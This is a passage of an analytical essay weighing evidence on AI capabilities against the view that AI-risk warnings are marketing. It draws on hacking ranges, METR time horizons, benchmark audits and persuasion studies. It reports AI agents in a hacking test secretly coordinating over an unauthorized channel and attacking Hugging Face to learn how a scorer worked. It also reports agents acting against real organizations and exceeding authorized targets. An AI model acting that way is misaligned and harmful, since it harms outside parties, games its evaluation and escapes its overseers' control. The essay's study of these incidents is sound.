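| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
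| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Three successes in only ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10 to 60 per cent, so the improvement from three to six on the first range could be luck. The first complete runs of Cooling Tower make that less likely.

AISI said in April that its test ranges were easier than real networks. They had no defenders watching for intruders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* said instead that Mythos "can't reliably" attack hardened networks, so its readers would have thought AISI had proven a limit that it hadn't tested.

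Some security professionals were doubtful for other reasons. Jowers (2026) wrote in *Mythos or mirage*, on the website of Airbus's security business, that in his field "unbridled enthusiasm usually precedes a sobering reality check". He was mainly addressing companies that might use Mythos to defend themselves, and warned them to look past the marketing to the operational problems it would bring. That is a reasonable doubt about whether the product is worth buying, but it has little bearing on whether an attacker could use it.

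AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, with help from a security company and advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Unlike the first range, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. So government specialists who had built the test and had no product to sell underestimated the models.

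Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution, most of them from AISI itself. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, one important Windows defence was off, and the network was small and tidy compared with a real company's. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a configuration mistake also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though they still had no passwords. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time under the same conditions, so the mistake can't by itself explain the newer models' success.

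Companies' own claims go further. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for hacking. A model earns that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Irregular, an outside evaluator, was less impressed. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52 per cent for evading detection, practically the same as the older model's 51. Zero Energy had no security staff to evade, so it barely tested this skill.

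### How long a job can it finish?

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, philanthropists provide most of its money, and AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. It shares offices with AI safety groups, so a suspicious reader may think its staff expect to find danger. But sceptics have also drawn some of their best evidence from its figures.

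METR pays people to do a set of mostly programming tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of finishing a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the model's "time horizon" and *b* determines how fast success drops as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so a model with a 12-hour horizon finishes about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. This doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours or that anyone can leave it unsupervised for a day. If *b* is 1, the same model has an 80 per cent chance of finishing a task that takes a person three hours.

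The horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Lee (2026) gives these figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and explains why the last one is unreliable. To locate the halfway point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its horizon could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. By May METR was reporting "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview, and said it couldn't reliably measure anything longer with those tasks. AISI had the same problem, because Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks in its basic hacking tests.

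Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the graph. He objects that the tasks are artificial and that METR timed too few people, many of them its own acquaintances. METR concedes the first point, acknowledging that a computer can mark the tasks automatically, that they involve nobody else, and that mistakes rarely have consequences. The second objection may matter less for the trend than for any single figure. If METR's human testers all took twice as long as they should have, every time horizon would be twice its true length, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. The trend would be wrong only if the error were bigger for long tasks than for short ones, which is possible, since METR has fewer human timings for the long ones.

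In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

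Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at marking philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program but much harder when the task is to judge an argument or choose what to research next.

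### Games without instructions

Critics often say that AI can only rearrange what was in its training data. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is a fairly good way to check this. It puts a model in a simple game it has not seen before, without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve essentially all of the games.

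When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up. OpenAI advertises a score of 99.9 per cent, which came from a set-up that lets the model keep a record of its own reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard set-up wipes this record after each move so that ARC Prize can compare different companies' models fairly.

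The higher figure is fair, because a human player who forgot her thoughts after every move would also do badly. But the lower figure is the one to compare with March's, and even that rise is far too large for a critic to attribute to how OpenAI set up the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize warns against reading too much into either score, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

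### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large number of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and they were supposed to stay inside the test.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. The first report therefore came from a company with no reason to make OpenAI's technology look impressive. On 26 August, METR published its own brief investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

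METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. This is more like Wiener's enchanted broom, and nothing in it suggests a plan to take over the world. Seymour may be right that language models have no inner goals, but these agents still attacked another company in pursuit of a test score.

AISI had a smaller incident in the same month. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times on 28 July, and that in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet. The agent was Anthropic's Mythos 5 in most of the 10 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in the rest. AISI had little to gain from announcing that it had lost control of its own test, and it asked readers to interpret the episode with caution.

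OpenAI said that Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack. With the attack in mind, it also built a test of what a model does when given a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. The result comes from the company's own test, and within weeks OpenAI had shelved Astra's successor because it did not reliably stay within its limits.

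### Evidence for the sceptics

A high score can mislead because the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of programming ability, asks a model to fix real software bugs. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed them. Of those, at least 59 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the test's problems during training. Faulty checks lower scores and seeing the problems in advance raises them, so nobody can tell whether the scores were too high or too low, or by how much. Epoch AI, a research group, also had to correct errors affecting 42 per cent of the problems in its mathematics test, FrontierMath.

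Passing a written test also doesn't show that a model can help someone do physical work. Many people fear that chatbots will help amateurs make biological weapons, and models do well on written questions about laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners a series of tasks in a laboratory. They let a random half use AI models and the rest use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all the tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

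This is the best direct evidence that access to a chatbot didn't turn beginners into competent biologists. But so few people in either group finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain that. The trial used models from mid-2025, and researchers don't seem to have published a similar one with newer models. Citing the result as proof that today's models are harmless is the same mistake as citing GPT-2's answer about the bear.

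Models have also disappointed at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers intended for a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two papers is a very small sample, and the authors may have been strict about their own subject. Still, the result fits METR's finding that models are much better at carrying out research than at judging its value.

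METR also compared AI and human researchers by cost. Volunteers had already made the training of a small language model 33 times faster, and the task was to speed it up further. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about $2,500 worth of effort for each further 1 per cent improvement. METR let each of six AI models spend up to $10,000. The best two achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models were random noise.

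In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the gap between AI's performance on tests and in ordinary work is growing. OpenAI and Google have both published figures on how their own staff use AI. By Naam's calculation, models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on METR's tests had implied the same success rate on tasks more than thirty times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, and an expert who already knows the software might be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the large gap that remains to real work being messy. The figures are unusually convincing because they come from two companies that would presumably like them to be higher.

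Naam had less to say about Anthropic, because the company publishes less. METR spent eleven weeks there and reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. That would be an early, mild version of the process Good described in 1965, except that people are still directing the work.

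Outsiders can't check the finding properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The measure also relies on tasks that are easy to mark, which are the tasks models do best. Anthropic's employees told METR that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. If all the employees were twelve times as productive, it would be hard to explain why the company was improving only 1.9 times as fast. It is sensible to doubt the employees' estimate, and critics who also doubt the 1.9 figure at least have good reason to ask for the evidence Anthropic removed.

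### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor, who write AI Snake Oil, gave the most developed case for doubt in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI is improving and think it could eventually matter as much as electricity. But they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and reorganizing work so that people benefit from the products. Factory owners took about forty years to benefit much from electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and their employees' jobs. A record test score shows progress only in the first stage, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to take decades.

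They also distinguish a system's ability from its power, arguing that a capable system can do little harm if nobody connects it to anything important, and that companies have reasons not to give important jobs to software they can't rely on. Tools for finding security flaws, they add, help defenders as well as attackers, since a company can find and fix its own flaws before attackers do. For these reasons, they would rather make society more resilient than restrict the development of models.

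The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. Nobody had decided to trust them with another company's computers, so businesses' slow adoption of AI gave no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that Hugging Face noticed the attack and kept operating, which is the sort of resilience they recommend. The short time left to prepare is a more serious problem for their argument. The NCSC expects freely downloadable models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, Help Net Security reports, and many organizations take longer than that to replace an old computer system. Attackers could then use these models with no company monitoring what they do.

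### Why people misjudge the systems

Most people have never seen the abilities that worry specialists. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 per cent of 5,119 American adults surveyed in February did not use chatbots, and 24 per cent used them every day. ChatGPT was by far the most popular, used by 44 per cent, and 6 per cent used Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI announced Astra for paying subscribers, without its full hacking abilities, so a person using a free chatbot in the autumn of 2026 was using a different product from the one AISI tested.

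AI's uneven performance adds to the confusion. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. An AI system that can't count the letters in a word may still be good at cryptography. We might reasonably expect otherwise, because people's abilities tend to go together. A letter-counting mistake is also funny and easy to pass on, whereas few people could follow a successful attack on a network even if they watched it.

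People's work also determines which tasks they see AI do. A programmer gives a model tasks that a computer can check, which are the ones it does best. A philosophy lecturer sees it assess arguments, which METR found it does less well than people. Both could describe their experience accurately and still disagree about whether AI is any good.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) tried to measure how well people know what AI can do. The survey asked 2,000 American adults whether AI already had each of 16 abilities and scored their answers. Only 24 per cent got 12 or more right, and 15 per cent got fewer than eight. Just under half knew that AI can deceive people. Among the high scorers, 79 per cent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of the low scorers.

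So people who underestimate AI seem to worry less about it. But the survey was commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter. Some of the correct answers are also alarming, such as that AI can already take steps to avoid being shut down. Anyone inclined to believe bad news about AI would score well on those questions without knowing more than others. A fairer test would leave out the questions about frightening abilities and check whether the pattern remained.

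The survey is evidence against the charge that denial is found mainly among academics and the left. In the lowest-scoring group, 78 per cent had no college degree, and members leaned Republican or moderate. More than half of the highest-scoring group had been to college. Bryson Gillette didn't ask respondents what they had studied, so humanities graduates could still be an exception. Self-described advanced or expert users held views closer to those of the low scorers, which suggests that confidence about AI is a poor sign of knowledge.

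In a German study, *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things AI might do or cause within ten years. The experts thought these developments more likely than the public did, but also less risky and more useful, perhaps because they understand the risks better or because they like the field they chose to work in. In either case, a critic who came to accept that AI is very capable wouldn't necessarily come to fear it.

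### From hacking to catastrophe

The tests show that current models can break into some simulated networks, and the July attack shows that AI agents can break into a real one. To cause an existential catastrophe, an AI system, or someone using it, would also have to get past people trying to stop it, do damage that humanity couldn't recover from, and keep going after people had noticed. No test has come close to showing that an AI system can do all of this.

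Officials who take the hacking results seriously also acknowledge their limits. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said that the Zero Energy results don't prove that AI can reliably defeat any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. These warnings concern break-ins and sabotage, which could do enormous damage without threatening human survival.

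Academics who distrust the industry can accept the same evidence. Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded a Spanish institute for AI research, said at the SMC Spain briefing that the extinction warnings are partly marketing, distraction and an attempt to shirk responsibility. His view is compatible with that of Nuria Oliver, who directs the ELLIS research institute in Alicante and said at the same event that today's tools are already dangerous, partly because they can behave in harmful ways that nobody foresaw.

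A critic who says that nobody has demonstrated a risk of extinction is therefore not engaging in capability denial, unless her reason is that AI can't really do anything. But her point is weaker than it sounds, because nobody could demonstrate an extinction in advance, and a test can examine only one of the abilities it would require. AISI plans to test one of these abilities with a version of Zero Energy in which the model starts outside the network and has to find its own way in.

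## How the view spreads and what changes minds

Few people read reports from AISI or METR. Most learn about AI risk from news stories, columns and posts. The idea that the warnings are a sales pitch suits these formats because readers can grasp it in one sentence and repeat it without technical knowledge.

### From an essay to a protest march

In September and October 2026, several outlets reprinted Serazio's essay on danger as a selling point. A reader who saw it in three places could easily think three writers had reached the same conclusion. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, so the reprints may have made the argument more convincing as well as better known. Repetition helps the warnings about AI risk in the same way. Jones complains that journalists kept repeating the researchers' "round numbers" and seldom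 asked for evidence.

The word "criti-hype" spread from a scholar's essay to a protest group in five years. Vinsel coined it in 2021. Bender and Hanna mocked AI hype on a podcast and then in a trade book, and Truthout published an extract. A columnist at The Indian Express argued against the warnings in September 2026. On 8 October, Jones's essay appeared on the website of Pull the Plug, a British campaign against AI, above an invitation to join a march.

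These works appeared in that order, but this doesn't show that each writer got the idea from the one before. Rushkoff, for example, dismissed the 2023 extinction statement without using Vinsel's term.

Jones thinks the warnings are hype, but he still wants his readers to protest. His essay is called *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, after the fable in which a wolf does eventually come, and he worries that exaggerated warnings have left people unable to recognize a real one. He says that when he hears of a new catastrophe, he can't tell whether it is real or whether "an IPO lurks around the corner".

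All these cases are anecdotes. They show that the view was easy to find in the autumn of 2026, but not how many people read it or came to believe it. Coxon's resignation post reached a huge audience, but we can't tell how many of them took it for a stunt. A researcher could learn more by taking a random sample of the replies, counting those that called the post marketing, and checking whether their share rose after the columns appeared.

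### What the news reported

Better evidence exists about the coverage of AI's harms in general. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected online articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to identify the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories, and they checked samples of its output by hand. They found 12,385 articles that reported at least one harm.

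Of the American articles, 37 per cent covered social, economic and environmental harms, such as growing inequality, and 31 per cent covered malicious use. Only 20 per cent covered a category that includes both AI escaping human control and ordinary failures, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. So stories about machines taking over were probably a small part of the coverage. AI Snake Oil's complaint that such stories crowd out other worries doesn't fit these figures well, although a few front-page stories can get more attention than hundreds of short ones.

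Within that category, left-leaning American outlets tended to write about what AI can't do, and right-leaning ones about the possibility that it could wipe out humanity. If the pattern is real, it suggests another reason humanities professors might dismiss the danger. American professors in these fields lean left, so they may read more often about AI's limits than about the threat it poses.

But Allaham and colleagues support this contrast with examples rather than counts of how often each kind of story appeared. Their right-leaning group contained only about 460 articles. They couldn't read most of the articles they found, many of which were behind paywalls, so the newspapers that professors subscribe to may be missing from their sample. They also didn't record whether an article called the warnings marketing.

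### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that Yudkowsky started. He spoke for about 13 minutes and then talked for 35 with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Kestin raised objections, for instance that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

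Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event, and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". They also asked how confident people were and whether they agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys.

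The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, which makes the change look larger than it was because the median could only move by whole ranges. If we treat each answer as the middle of its range, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer as before, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Agreement with the extinction statement rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 per cent.

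People who said they had known little about the subject moved the most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Soares and Kestin asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone who had just changed her mind might have looked back and decided that she hadn't known much. That could make newcomers seem the most affected even if familiarity made no difference. An hour of argument would plausibly affect newcomers most, since experts have usually heard the arguments already, but the expert row includes only two people.

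There was no control group either. The organizers could have created one by randomly choosing half of the people who wanted to attend, giving them the talk a week later, and surveying everyone on the first evening. People who had just listened to a speaker for an hour may have wanted to give the answer he hoped for, even anonymously. Those who found him unconvincing may also have been less willing to fill in a second survey.

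Soares and Kestin note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they take as further evidence that these people really changed their minds. They may have, but a good speaker can also make people more confident of something false. Becoming more certain in an hour isn't clearly an improvement when experts disagree so widely.

The biggest problem with using this survey to learn what would change a sceptic's mind is the audience. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. People who think extinction warnings are a sales pitch don't usually spend an evening at a talk about them. The survey also had no questions about whether the warnings were marketing or what respondents had studied.

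### Experiments with texts

Researchers have also tested short texts on people who didn't choose to read them. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues randomly assigned American residents to read one of five packets of articles and analysed answers from 815 of them. The 97 who read a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks came away with a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less trust in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI.

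The same experiment gives us a rough test of Serazio's argument. If warnings about AI's dangers also advertise its power, people who have just read that AI may soon rival nuclear weapons should expect it to be more capable at work. Hou and colleagues asked whether AI would equal or replace doctors, teachers and other experts, and whether people would prefer it to a human. On average, the answers hardly changed, and the analysis favoured little or no effect. The warnings made people like AI less without noticeably raising their opinion of what it could do. But the experiment had only 97 participants and only compared their answers before and after reading the warnings, and investors might react differently.

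The other four packets described AI systems neutrally, two in human terms (models that "think") and two in mechanical terms. The wording made little difference to readers' opinions. Bender, who has long objected to describing AI in human terms, co-wrote a 2024 study that also found no overall effect on trust. Hearing about machines that think for years could still have an effect, even if a single sitting doesn't.

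How much readers already know may matter more than the wording. The experts in Field's study, some of whom knew the arguments well, barely changed their views after five minutes of reading. Wilson, who favours spreading short explanations of the danger, reports a pilot study in which 52 per cent of people were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. That would fit the Harvard pattern, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot by someone who hopes the method works.

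Two larger randomized experiments found a similar pattern on other subjects. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In one experiment, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, it was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. The stories made both problems feel closer than a story written by an expert did, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. For science funding, the effect was clearly larger among people who had known little about the subject. For satellites, it was clearly larger among such people only when the comparison group had written about something unrelated.

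Feeling close to a problem didn't always change what people wanted done about it. Support for protecting satellites was about half a standard deviation higher than among people given the expert's story, so a typical person supported it more than about 70 per cent of that group did. The difference in support for science funding was less than a third as large. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a smaller effect there because science funding is a more divisive subject. If they are right and AI becomes more divisive, stories about it may change fewer minds.

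Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about extinction less. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The test only ranks messages against each other, so the result doesn't show that the extinction messages had no effect. People can also find a message about children more stirring without doubting the one about extinction.

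Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by people's reluctance to think about death. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a belief that talk of AI risk is a sales pitch would explain the result just as well.

### Who gives the warning

The firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups in the summer of 2026 and changed the messenger between them. Conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. In July the script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

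In August Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them. The story probably worked better than the executives, but we can't tell by how much, because the firm also changed other parts of the script, didn't assign people to scripts at random and gives no sample size.

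Liberals were the ones convinced by executives, which is odd because they were also more likely to tell CBS News that AI companies want power. Distrust of the companies was widespread that summer. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that in a July poll of the most competitive congressional districts, 65 per cent viewed AI companies unfavourably and 23 per cent favourably. People can evidently dislike a company and still listen when its chief executive says that his product is dangerous.

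A 1966 experiment may explain why AI executives' warnings don't persuade people who see AI risk as hype. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read a convicted criminal's views on how much power prosecutors should have. He changed hardly any minds when he argued for less power, but he was very persuasive when he argued for more, which was against his own interest. An executive who says that AI might kill everyone also seems to be speaking against his own interest, but people who accept the hype view hear the warning as an advertisement, so it loses that advantage with them.

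None of these studies gave people the same warning from a company employee, an independent academic and a critic of the industry, so we can't tell from them whom the public believes most. Field came closest, using three warnings by Stuart Russell, a computer science professor, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. But the passages made different arguments, and 111 experts divided among four texts are too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

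A good test would also question people again weeks later. In 1951 Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles but named either a trusted or a distrusted source. They attributed one article, on atomic submarines, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed more minds at first, but after four weeks the difference had disappeared, perhaps because the students remembered the argument and no longer connected it with its source. Later researchers found this effect only under certain conditions. If it happens with AI, some people who dismiss Altman's warning when they first hear it will partly believe it a few weeks later.

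### Five proposed responses

People who think the warnings are worth considering have suggested several ways to answer someone who calls the warnings marketing. Below, "untested" means only that none of the studies above tried the idea.

The simplest approach is to concede the commercial motive by saying that a warning may well help the company, and then to ask whether the warning is true. This is untested, but Hovland's wartime research suggests it might work on educated listeners who disagree. The concession is also honest where the motive is real. It could backfire if the listener thinks the motive settles the matter and takes the concession as an admission that the warning is hype.

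Citing independent tests instead of executives has been partly tested. Engagious participants found an actual event more convincing than three famous names. The Hugging Face story should also suit a suspicious listener, since the victim was the first to report it. But that story has intruders and a victim, which make it more interesting than a table of success rates on a simulated network. Such a table is often better evidence, and Engagious didn't test one.

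Letting sceptics use current systems is untested as a way to change their minds. It would probably help someone whose idea of AI dates from 2023, but there is little reason to expect it to make people more worried. Navigator Research found in December 2025 that 77 per cent of Americans used AI and 70 per cent were concerned about its growing use, so many users were also concerned. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that in a survey of 403 Americans, neither education nor self-rated knowledge of AI predicted how concerned people were. Someone who spends a week with a helpful chatbot won't see it break into a network, and may reasonably come away more impressed and less afraid.

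Campaigners often recommend starting with present harms and moving on to future ones. Studies have tested parts of this advice. Trippenbach's respondents preferred messages about jobs and children, Hoes and Gilardi found that worries about present and future harms don't generally compete, and both Engagious scripts began with current problems. No study compared a script that linked the two kinds of harm with one that didn't.

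Using a present harm to argue for larger AI risks is honest only if the harm is evidence of those risks. A translator losing their job is a real harm, but it isn't evidence that AI will escape human control. The Hugging Face attack is a better example because it caused harm and involved agents ignoring the limits their makers had set, which is what people fear on a larger scale.

Using speakers trained in the humanities is untested too. If group loyalty affects what people believe about AI, a literature professor may listen more readily to a historian than to an engineer. But a professor who reads for hidden motives may ask why the organizers picked a historian. A historian would help more by sharing what she knows, such as how tobacco or nuclear companies talked about danger, than by making an engineer's argument sound more familiar.

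### Informing and persuading

All five responses treat the view that AI risk is hype as a mistake to correct. People who hold it could fairly object, since they didn't ask to have their minds changed and parts of the view may be right. If warnings do make money for AI companies, a campaign that persuaded people otherwise would leave them worse informed. Anyone who wants to counter the view should first say which of its claims is false and how they know.

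It also matters whether the aim is to inform people or to persuade them. Someone who wants to inform people gives them what they need to judge for themselves, even if it moves them the other way, rather than choosing whatever will win them over. Engagious says openly that it planned to start with people's existing concerns about AI and then "harness that credibility to introduce catastrophic risks". That is ordinary political work, but it is also close to what critics accuse the industry of doing.

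The As-If Machine raises the same difficulty because it can make a disaster feel close whether or not the disaster is likely.

Whether someone includes counterarguments may be a good way to tell if they aim to teach people about AI risk or to raise concern about it. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* describes a survey of about 570 people. When they read only arguments that AI is dangerous, their estimates of existential risk rose slightly, by 1.3 per cent on average. When they also read counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. A language model wrote this summary, so the figures are provisional. If they are right, a campaigner trying to raise concern would leave out the counterarguments that a teacher would include.

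Better information should correct exaggerated warnings as well as complacency. After Soares's talk, the median member of his audience put the risk at about 70 per cent. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent, though their question didn't tell them to assume that companies would carry on unimpeded. The researchers could be wrong, but someone who had never heard their figure would learn from it and might well lower her estimate.

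To check whether a talk or an article informs people, we could ask them factual questions before and after it, with a mix that includes some alarmed people would get wrong and some dismissive people would. For example, dismissive people might be wrong about whether an AI model has taken over a simulated company network with strong security settings, and alarmed people might be wrong about whether chatbots turned beginners into competent biologists in the trial with mid-2025 models. If an audience left more frightened but answered fewer questions correctly than before, the speaker would have persuaded them without informing them.
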